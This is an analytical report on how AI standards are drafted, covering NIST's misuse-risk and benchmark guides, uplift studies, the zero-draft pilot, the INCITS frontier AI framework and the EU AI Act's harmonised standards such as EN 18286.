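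NIST's change to practice 2.1 matters at least as much. In the first draft, developers were to identify and document an unacceptable level of risk, with a threshold for each threat. In the second draft, they are to match the model's expected capabilities with suitable safeguards and other measures. They should still consider their risk tolerance, but the documentation for this practice no longer includes thresholds. An auditor who could have compared a test result with a stated limit now has to judge whether the measures are "proportionate". NIST also made the advice on red teams less strict. In the first draft, developers were to rely on outside experts with meaningful independence, but in the second, independence is one factor to consider.

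The second draft keeps some of the strictest advice, including that developers should adjust or halt development of a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands until they have adequately managed the risk of theft. NIST also added three appendices, which cover measuring misuse risk, applying the guide to chemical and biological weapons, and applying it to cyberattacks. The second draft therefore gives developers much more help with testing a model, but it is less definite about which results should stop a release.

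### How far comments explain the changes

Several commenters saw their feedback reflected in the second draft. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had also commented on the first draft, called the second "a marked improvement" (CDT, 2025).

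A match between a comment and a later change does not prove that the comment caused the change. NIST published no table of decisions like the IAEA's, and it could have taken the same idea from several sources. For example, the recommendation to use marginal risk that SIIA quoted came from a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which belongs to the same government department as NIST. NIST might have added the statement on marginal risk without any letter from industry.

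Still, so many of the changes match specific requests that comments probably had some effect. NIST seems to have been more willing to add material than to reorganise it. Commenting on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that the objectives follow a model's life from before training until after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives in the same order and added a diagram showing where each belongs in the lifecycle.

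Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had mixed results. Its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after deployment and for guidance on systems of interacting AI agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to another. NIST expanded practice 6.3, which had covered protections for employees who report problems, to include reporting channels for the public. It added no practice on interacting agents, although that risk has become more important as companies deploy agents in large teams.

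A comment can also be effective without making the public safer. The trade association's letter was specific and well argued, and the parts of Objective 5 that it criticised became weaker. Groups that want to keep a strict practice therefore have a reason to write in support of it, even if they have no changes to propose.

None of this produced a final text. In July 2024 Conrad Stosz, the centre's head of policy, expected one later that year, according to MeriTalk. That was reasonable, since NIST had just finalised three other AI documents about three months after releasing them as drafts. But President Trump took office five days after the second draft came out and revoked the executive order on which the draft was partly based. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, the latest step recorded by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. NIST's list of the centre's updates showed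 no final version in early December 2026.

NIST cited the draft in AI 800-2 in January 2026, so its ideas can still spread through later documents. But a company that says it follows AI 800-1 has to specify which draft it means, because only the first draft recommends documented risk thresholds.

### AI 800-2 and the statistics of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The guide is intended for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and at outside organisations that test it. In writing it, NIST drew on its experience evaluating frontier models with American companies.

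The draft has nine practices in three parts, which follow the order of an evaluator's work. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and select a benchmark. They then design the test, run it, keep track of the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results, share the details and make suitably qualified claims about what they found.

NIST describes some of the practices it advises as "emerging", such as measuring a model's worst behaviour and releasing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did during a test. It also asked commenters which practices were emerging and which were established. This is close to the labelling the software association had wanted in AI 800-1. The label helps companies see which practices they should experiment with and legislators see which may be too early to require.

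Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, shows what the advice involves. A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons that NIST identifies. The model may respond differently each time it attempts the same task, and a different set of similar tasks would have given a different score. In the simplest case, with *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

variance = *V*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

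Here *V* measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and *W* measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task.

Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks on a single run. Agent A completes the same 70 tasks on every run, while Agent B has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. For A, *V* is 0.21 and *W* is zero; for B, *V* is zero and *W* is 0.21. After one run, both scores have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the evaluator cannot tell the agents apart. After five attempts at each task, B's standard error falls to about 2 points, but A's stays at 4.6 because repeating the same tasks gives no information about how it would do on others.

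The repeated runs also show that A fails on only 30 tasks. A company could use A for the other 70 and give those 30 to a person. It could not do this with B, which might fail on any task. NIST warns that the analysis may leave out other influences, such as the format of the instructions, so the score could change under slightly different conditions even if the standard error is small.

### What the Princeton researchers asked for

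Agent B is unreliable, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST had paid too little attention to reliability. The comment draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and it divides reliability into four parts. For an agent that handles refunds, these would be whether it treats the same request the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes when a customer words the request differently (robustness), whether it can tell when it is likely to make a mistake (predictability), and how much harm its mistakes do (safety).

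They attached each request to a numbered practice, which makes it easy for NIST's staff to see where a change would go.

| Practice | What NIST wrote | What the researchers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, objectives | Mainly concerned with capability, though many practices also suit properties such as robustness | List reliability as a standard objective beside capability |
| 2.1, test design | The number of attempts per task is a setting that balances cost against uncertainty | Make repeated attempts a basic requirement; vary the wording and conditions; ask the agent how confident it is |
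| 3.1, analysis | Quantify the uncertainty in the results | Also report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were |
| 3.2, sharing | Releasing transcripts is an emerging practice | Treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety |
| 3.3, claims | Qualify claims about the results | Warn readers not to infer reliability from accuracy or from a single run |

The case for transcripts is particularly strong. The researchers checked the full records of a customer service benchmark and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The final scores did not show this because they counted a wrong refund and a harmless formatting error equally as failures.

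They also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They described their results as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and companies have since released much more capable models. Newer agents may be more reliable, but evaluators would need to run them on the same tasks repeatedly to find out.

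Cost is a better argument against requiring repetition. Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, which is trivial for a short question but expensive for a task that takes an agent a day. NIST could recommend repetition in general and let evaluators make fewer attempts on long tasks if they report how many they made.

Predictability is harder to turn into a practice because the scores depend on the quality of the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from one benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. NIST could reasonably include this measurement as an emerging practice until evaluators have benchmarks with fewer grading errors.

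Outsiders will find it difficult to trace the effect of such comments. NIST said in its announcement that it did not plan to publish them, though others might obtain them through disclosure rules. Only comments that their writers publish themselves, as the Princeton researchers did, can easily be compared with a later draft. More than eight months after the deadline, the centre's updates included no revised version.

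The centre published two related documents. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, NIST wanted to correct common faults such as hiding assumptions and confusing different measures of performance. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment.

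### SP 2400-801 and the measurement of uplift

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own. To assess misuse risk, developers also need to know how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a first draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in which "SI" is the government's new term for AI. The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2 and about 45 for the first draft of AI 800-1.

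Uplift studies supply evidence that AI 800-1 called for but did not fully explain how to obtain. To assess marginal risk, a developer has to compare its model with the tools an attacker already has. The most direct method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign some participants to use the model and others to work without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) examines the methodological challenges of such studies and possible solutions.

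One difficulty is recruiting enough participants. Suppose 20 people attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model and 20 without it. Eight succeed with the model and five without it, so the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44 points, so the model might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about +6 to +24 points. Few developers can recruit 400 suitable people and supervise them in a laboratory before every release.

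A guide to uplift studies can borrow many practices from medicine and the social sciences. Researchers in those fields assign participants at random, decide before the study how they will measure success, record who dropped out, and report the uncertainty of the result. AI evaluators can already do all of this, and auditors can check their work against the study's plan and records.

Other choices have no settled answer, including what the comparison group may use. If its members have no AI, the study exaggerates the effect of releasing one more model, because attackers can already use older ones. If they have the previous model, each release in a series could look harmless even when the combined effect is large. For example, five models that each add four points to the success rate add 20 points in total. A standard could recommend reporting both comparisons, but researchers have not settled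 which one companies should use to decide whether to release a model.

It is also unclear how well volunteers represent attackers. NIST acknowledged in AI 800-1 that evaluators may lack an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge. Students who spend an afternoon on a task may give up on problems that a determined group would solve in a month. Researchers also have to use safe substitutes for the most dangerous steps, so they need further evidence that success with the substitute predicts success with the real step.

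Developers also release new models faster than researchers can complete a large trial. By the time results are available, people may be using a stronger model or may have become better at using the old one. If an agent can carry out most of a task by itself, evaluators may learn more by testing it directly than by studying how much it helps people. Drafters of an uplift guide therefore need to say when evaluators should use a different method.

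### Key practices beside open questions

Government institutes that test AI cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST, the Network has published a list of key practices and open questions, a format that separates settled matters from unsettled ones. These correspond to recommended practices and directions for development, respectively.

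This format has an advantage over the layout of AI 800-1, which puts the scientific problems in one chapter and the practices they affect in another. When a practice and the related question are side by side, a reader can see how far the practice goes. The format also makes it harder to hide a disagreement behind vague wording, because drafters who cannot agree on an instruction can list the question openly.

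Before an item can move from the questions to the practices, someone has to make it narrow enough for evidence to settle. "How should evaluators measure an agent's reliability?" is too broad, but several institutes could test whether a second attempt at each task changes which agent looks better, using different models and benchmarks. If they get similar answers and the method is affordable, they can write an instruction and specify the records that would show whether an evaluator followed it.

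Usually only part of an open question would become a recommended practice. There is already enough evidence to recommend that evaluators run short tasks more than once and report how much the results vary. How consistent an agent must be before a company lets it make irreversible payments would remain open, and more data alone won't settle it because the answer depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept.

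Institutes can test each other's methods by evaluating the same model, as the British and American institutes have done. A more basic problem, which may take longer to solve, is that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", as NIST wrote in a post on open questions in AI measurement. Two institutes could get the same score from the same benchmark and still be wrong about what it means.

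### From a workshop to a programme of work

NIST also collects opinions before drafting. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. The incidents included attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November.

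Participants discussed how organisations manage incidents now, which existing guidelines help, where the gaps are, and who is responsible for what. NIST then listed future work. The most definite item is to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61, where NIST has to adapt an established practice to AI.

The other items are closer to directions for development. NIST will explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also lists work on monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly deletes customer data. The shop can restore its backups using ordinary cybersecurity guidance. To find out why the agent deleted the data, the shop may need records that only the model's developer has, and their contract may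 not oblige the developer to investigate. Drafters would have to settle who keeps which records before recommending how to share them.

Workshop participants had limited control over the result. The White House had already made incident response a priority in its AI Action Plan, and NIST chose which of the participants' points to act on. NIST, the NSA and CISA had also published a joint guide on incident readiness in October, before the workshop report. But people who contribute at this stage can influence which documents NIST writes and how it divides up the subject. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed rearranging AI 800-1 only after NIST had organised a whole draft around seven objectives, when the change would have required much more work.

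## From government draft to consensus standard: NIST's zero drafts and the INCITS frontier AI project

NIST publishes its practice guides under its own name and decides when each one is finished. Since March 2025 it has also run a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals for other organisations to finish. NIST gives each draft to a formal standards committee, whose members can change any part of it.

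NIST started the pilot because people it consulted kept saying that AI standards take too long to write and that too few kinds of people help write them. Including more people can slow the work further, because a larger committee has more objections to resolve. A patients' group or a small software company can rarely pay someone to attend meetings for the three years an ISO project may take, but it may be able to spend a day commenting on a draft by email.

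### From a choice of topics to a proposal

NIST proposed four topics and asked the public which mattered most, how broad each should be, and what existing work to build on. It chose the documentation of AI datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. It left out a map of AI concepts, as well as technical measures such as watermarks against the risks of synthetic content, but may return to both topics if it extends the pilot. NIST wanted topics with "a science-backed body of work", which favours subjects where a committee can already recommend practices.

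For each topic, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline, collects comments, writes an initial draft, and revises it through further rounds of comment. People can send a letter, a list of points or a marked-up copy, and organisations can host listening sessions for NIST's staff. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, also lists NIST's AI consortium as a source of input.

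NIST plans to submit the documentation draft to INCITS/AI, part of the ANSI-accredited InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). INCITS/AI represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a project and SC 42 accepts it, the text goes through the usual ISO/IEC stages. NIST does not expect to maintain it after that. In 2025 the agency expected to have no more influence than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", but still as one of many contributors.

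Much of the pilot's openness ends at this handover. If a charity persuaded NIST by email to add a recommendation, it would have to defend the recommendation again, at INCITS or through another country's national body, to members who never agreed to it. The charity would still be better off than if it had started there, because opponents would have to argue for deleting a sentence already in the text.

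It is too early to tell whether the pilot saves time. NIST published its first full draft 16 months after announcing the project, and the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow a project have not yet begun. If SC 42 started work in early 2027 and used all of that time, the standard would reach the approval stage in early 2030. A thorough draft could let the committee skip a stage, but only if its members mostly agree with it.

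### The documentation draft and its templates

Many developers publish documents about their models, often called model cards, but these have no common format. A hospital comparing two models may find detailed test results for one and only a list of intended uses for the other. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (September 2025) outlined a standard with shared templates for these public documents. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) turned the outline into a full draft, which NIST released in late July 2026 with comments due by 16 September.

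The draft lists eight qualities that documentation should have, including being correct, clear and up to date. These principles can conflict. For example, details about training data help a buyer judge a model but may reveal private information about the people in the data. The templates turn the principles into fields that a company fills in.

The table shows the template for models. The base template is meant to suit any organisation. The default profile is a more detailed version that should suit most of them.

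| Field | What a company would describe | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Enough to tell which model the document is about | Required | Required |
| Intended use | The tasks and settings the model is for | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | The licence and any prohibited uses | Optional | Required if outsiders can get the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
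| Design | The model's structure, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | The data and procedures used to train it | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | How the developer tested it, and the results | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | How the developer updates it and handles incidents | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | The policies and practices the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

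Between the outline and the draft, NIST became stricter about a document's form and more lenient about its content. The outline recommended that companies use the templates and fill in every field. In the draft, a document "shall" follow the template's structure. Information that matches a field has to appear under that field, and unrelated information may not appear there. A company that publishes test results therefore has to put them under "Evaluation", where a buyer or a search engine can find them. But a company with poor results need not publish any, because a document that only identifies the model would conform to the base template.

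The default profile is more demanding, but it only recommends including test results, so a developer could leave them all out and still claim conformity. It recommends an analysis of a model's risks only if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to that model or a similar one. For datasets, it requires the analysis under the same condition, and the draft does not explain the difference. A new kind of model with no record of harm falls outside both rules, even though its buyers have the least other evidence to rely on.

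Profiles could also fix this. Anyone can write one for a particular subject area, country or level of risk. A profile can add fields to the base template and make optional ones required, but it cannot relax the template's requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz expect, for example, that a profile for medical datasets would require a privacy policy and one for astronomical images would not. A profile for frontier AI could require the evaluation field and add the items from STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A company claiming conformity has to state which profile it used, so readers would know whether it had chosen the stricter one.

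### What commenters asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on the outline (Richards, 2025). The Chamber liked the flexible design of the model template but wanted less prescriptive language. It also asked NIST to omit the type of algorithm, the model's size and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how quickly a model adjusts during training. It argued that documenting training data in detail could break licence terms, help attackers and expose companies to lawsuits.

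NIST kept all three items but made them optional. The field on training "should" describe the procedure, including hyperparameters, in the outline, but only "may" do so in the July version. NIST compromised on training data. The default profile recommends a separate document for each dataset but lets a developer relax the requirements for information it does not have or cannot reveal. If the dataset is secret, the developer should still describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need.

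These changes match the Chamber's requests, but others may have requested them too. NIST had itself asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or suggested.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, the civil liberties group that also commented on AI 800-1, wanted the standard to address whole systems more fully. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. NIST defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the standard excludes a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, even if the developer never offers the model without it. Someone reading about the model alone could overestimate or underestimate the product's danger.

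NIST and the Center disagreed about whether system documentation was ready to be covered. The Center had found several research frameworks for it and asked NIST at least to acknowledge its importance and name it as future work. In July NIST still saw a "dearth of literature" to build on, but a note in the draft's scope now leaves system documentation to future work. NIST also asked reviewers how it could cover some components without covering entire systems. The Center had also wanted advice for organisations of different sizes, and the July text adds that companies should adjust their procedures to their size and capacity.

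Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that companies consulting their audience consider explaining what input they received, what they did with it and why, since this can increase trust. Their own draft gives no such account of the comments on the outline, so commenters have to compare the outline and the draft themselves, as they did with NIST's earlier documents.

Vocabulary may also be a problem in the final version. NIST wrote the draft using ISO/IEC's terminology, including its definitions of "AI system" and "AI model". Since September, federal agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead. If NIST changes the terms, SC 42 will probably have to change them back.

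### The unfinished draft on testing

The second zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. NIST (2025) announced an outline and took comments until 12 September 2025. The standard would help organisations design a suitable set of tests for their own system and serve as a framework around ISO/IEC's more specific testing standards. It would not recommend particular methods, whereas AI 800-2 gives detailed advice on benchmarks.

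A general framework is easier for a committee to agree on, because a bank and a robot maker can both use it. But as with STREAM, a company could follow every step and still use a poor test.

Commenters included the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) welcomed the project and offered advice based on member firms' expertise and the consensus they had developed.

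NIST's testing draft has progressed more slowly than its documentation draft. At the end of July 2026, NIST's page on the pilot still listed only an outline for testing, more than ten months after comments closed. In its 2025 outline for documentation, NIST had left placeholders for further testing fields and asked commenters how to fill them. The July documentation draft adds optional fields for third-party evaluation and for how stable the results are. Companies therefore have a place to report such tests before NIST has published its draft on how to plan them.

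### The INCITS project on frontier AI

INCITS has also started its own standard on frontier AI, INCITS 594, which ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced on 16 June. The planned "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" concerns distinct risks to public safety and security, such as new cyber or biological threats, and is meant to cover the whole process of managing them.

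The INCITS drafters can be much more specific than NIST was in its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers every kind of AI system. They can also leave harms such as bias in hiring software to other standards. This narrower scope makes agreement easier, but if a frontier model causes a familiar kind of harm on a much larger scale, companies and assessors may disagree about whether the risk is "unique" to frontier AI.

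ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join by contacting INCITS. Participants can help write the standard from the start, whereas members of the public can only comment on a zero draft. Because INCITS is an accredited developer, it must follow ANSI's rules on balance and written answers to objections.

The developers are nonetheless likely to have a strong influence, because of their expertise and staff. ANSI's announcement quotes Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS/AI, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole was due to moderate a session on the project at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

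ANSI's announcement gave no date for a draft. It also did not mention SC 42, but Israni's committee represents the United States there, so INCITS could publish the framework as an American standard and later propose it to SC 42. INCITS also adopts international standards. ANSI sells ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, as an INCITS standard with identical content. If SC 42 wrote a different framework for frontier AI, INCITS would have to decide whether to keep its own or adopt the international one.

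### Which parts of the framework could contain practices

INCITS can draw on the safety frameworks that frontier developers have written for themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares these with international risk management standards. The companies have introduced concrete mechanisms, including lists of risks, events that trigger a new evaluation, and capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards). Some also have channels for reporting incidents or arrange outside assessments.

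But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found unresolved problems at every stage of the process. The paper reviewed the literature on five stages drawn mainly from ISO's general risk management standard and its AI counterpart. For each stage, the table gives a practice that a standard could recommend today and a question that it could only list as a direction for development.

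| Stage | What it involves | A possible practice | A possible direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Setting the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk | List intended uses and foreseeable misuses | How to anticipate misuse when a model's abilities depend on the tools that users connect to it |
| Identification | Finding sources of risk and the events they could cause | Check the model against a list of known threats | How to find threats that are not on the list |
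| Analysis | Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is | Test for dangerous capabilities and report the uncertainty | How to get from a test score to the probability of an attack |
| Evaluation | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Name the person who decides and record the reasons | How much risk to the public is acceptable |
| Mitigation | Reducing the risk until it is acceptable | Use several safeguards and pay a red team to attack them | How to measure whether the safeguards would fail together |

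Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of what experts already agree on. Drafters could use these types to decide what kind of statement to write.

A committee cannot settle a scientific disagreement by voting, so it should name a direction for further development. For example, scientists disagree about how to infer the probability of an attack from a test score. Where the problem is poor implementation, the committee should make a firm recommendation. According to the paper, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and adoption of model cards is uneven. Frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature, but a company can still write down the misuses it already knows about, and an auditor can ask to see the list.

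The committee will have to resolve conflicts with established risk management, and more research may not help. ISO's general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, a developer could weigh a danger to the public against its commercial prospects. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the second definition, which better suits a framework about public safety.

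Capability thresholds raise a related difficulty because they describe what a model can do, whereas risk in Guide 51 depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A model that could help design a pathogen poses little risk if nobody outside a secure laboratory can use it, and a great deal if anyone can download it. INCITS could accept thresholds as a temporary substitute for estimates of probability, but it would need to say so, or companies might treat staying below a threshold as proof that the risk is acceptable.

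The drafters should not assume that stages with few listed problems are ready for firm recommendations. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list may mean researchers do not yet understand a subject well enough to identify its problems. They also left out monitoring, communication and record-keeping to keep the paper manageable. A framework for the whole process has to cover these, so INCITS would have to survey them separately.

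### How to tell whether a standard works

After a standard is finished, someone still has to check whether it achieves anything. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies "do not track the impact of their standards once completed". *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a method for doing so. NIST published the 2026 report, but an outside contractor wrote it, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

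Lane's method starts with a "theory of change", a written account of how the work on a standard should lead to its goals. It has five parts: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. For the documentation standard, the inputs would include experts' time, and the activities would include drafting and answering comments. The output would be the published templates. One outcome might be that buyers choose suitable models more quickly, which would serve the goals of innovation and public trust. Evaluators can use the account to see where the process failed. If few companies use the templates, the companies may not have heard of them, which publicity could fix, or the templates may not suit their needs.

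It is harder to show that the standard caused an improvement, because companies that adopt a voluntary standard early may already be better run than the others. Suppose that before the templates are published, hospitals need an average of 10 days to assess a model from a company that later adopts them, and 12 days for other companies' models. A year after publication, the averages are six days and 10 days. The adopters are now four days ahead, but they were already two days ahead before publication, so the better estimate is that the templates save two days. Even this assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the templates.

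Evaluators would need several kinds of data to do this:

- which companies adopted the standard, when, and how fully
- the same measurements from before and after they adopted it
- comparable companies that did not adopt it
- other changes in the same period, such as new laws, better models or other standards

A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, but Lane notes that they can be extremely expensive, and companies may refuse to let a researcher decide which standards they follow. Evaluations based on existing data can be much cheaper. Lane recommends starting with a feasibility study and involving the people affected from the beginning, ideally while the standard is still being developed. NIST could still collect the "before" measurements for its documentation standard, because no final version exists.

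Evaluators also have to measure the right thing. If a survey found that people trusted models with longer documentation more, this would not show that the models deserved that trust. A result from one industry also may not hold in another. For example, a template that helps hospitals choose software might do little for a film studio.

The INCITS framework would be especially difficult to evaluate. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if all of them adopted the framework there would be no comparison group. The worst harms are also rare, so five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the framework worked. Evaluators could instead study an earlier outcome, such as how often outside testers find a dangerous capability that the developer missed. They would need test results from before the companies adopted the framework, which INCITS could ask the companies to share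 while it is still writing the text.

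## Europe's harmonised standards for the AI Act

INCITS is writing its frontier AI framework without a law that calls for one, whereas the European Union began with a law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act imposes duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and some software for the police. The Act states these duties in general terms, and experts write harmonised standards on how to meet them. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with these duties, but it can also show compliance in another way.

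### From a legal duty to a harmonised standard

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by limiting the law to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this approach. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a standardisation request, in which it specifies the legal requirements a standards body should cover. It sent its request on the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It issued the first version in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission's questions-and-answers page lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. General-purpose models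 have a separate code of practice, which does not create a presumption of compliance.

CEN and CENELEC write the standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials are registered as observers. These officials explain the law to the drafters and point out problems early, but they do not write text or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

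When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. National bodies collect comments in their own countries, then vote on the draft and send comments to JTC 21. The committee normally revises the text, and the national bodies approve or reject the result in a formal vote.

The Commission then assesses the standard against a checklist. Among other things, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, avoid interpreting the law, and contain tests others can reproduce. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption then takes effect, so a regulator who thinks a provider has broken the rules has to prove it.

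The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard falls short of the law. It can also write its own "common specifications" when CEN and CENELEC deliver an inadequate standard. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

### EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process

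EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records a company uses to control its work. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of the early steps.

| Step | Who is responsible | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
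| Approval of the project | CEN and CENELEC | October 2024 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | October 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July and already called it harmonised, but providers that relied on it that summer had no presumption of compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert, the presumption dates from 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

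The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard from 2023, for Article 17 but rejected it because it has a different concept of risk and a different purpose. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286*, a set of slides for the British standards body BSI, that ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, whereas the standard EN 18286 is about whether each of its AI systems complies with the Act. A company can also choose among the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Smith notes that the drafters of EN 18286 could not offer this choice, since a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider.

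EN 18286 defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring program popular with employers would therefore be of poor quality if it broke the Act's rules on data or human oversight.

This definition makes the standard less useful outside the law it was written for. Naderi and colleagues examined how the clauses would apply to a provider whose system is not high-risk. About 47% still worked as written and 37% needed reinterpretation. The remaining 16% did not apply, because they implement duties that such a provider does not have. A certificate for such a company would mean little unless it listed the rules the company had applied to itself.

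### What outsiders could see of the enquiry

The enquiry on EN 18286 lasted 12 weeks. Besides the national bodies, 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could comment, including trade unions and equality bodies. It was harder for members of the public to take part. A reader commenting on Smith's article asked where people outside the CEN process could find the draft. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), published its version for comment on 20 February, four weeks after the European enquiry had closed, and charged at least €149.80 for it. Germans who responded by DIN's deadline of 20 April could still influence Germany's vote in June, but they had missed the stage meant for technical comments.

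It is also hard to find out what the comments achieved. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, participants should not pass working documents to anyone outside the process. Without comment tables like the IAEA's, outsiders can only compare versions. In the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chapter on developing a system ends at clause 8.7. The BSI slides from July 2026 also mention clauses 8.8 and 8.9, so JTC 21 evidently rearranged some of the text after the enquiry, but outsiders can't tell from the new numbering whose objections it accepted.

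### From Article 17 to an assessor's questions

Article 17 requires procedures for testing a system before, during and after its development, including how often the tests take place. The matching clause in the enquiry draft is 8.4, on verification and validation. Naderi and colleagues summarise it as "V&V gates", meaning checks that a system must pass before it moves to the next stage. They add that a company can use the same documented procedures for all its systems but must keep separate evidence for each one.

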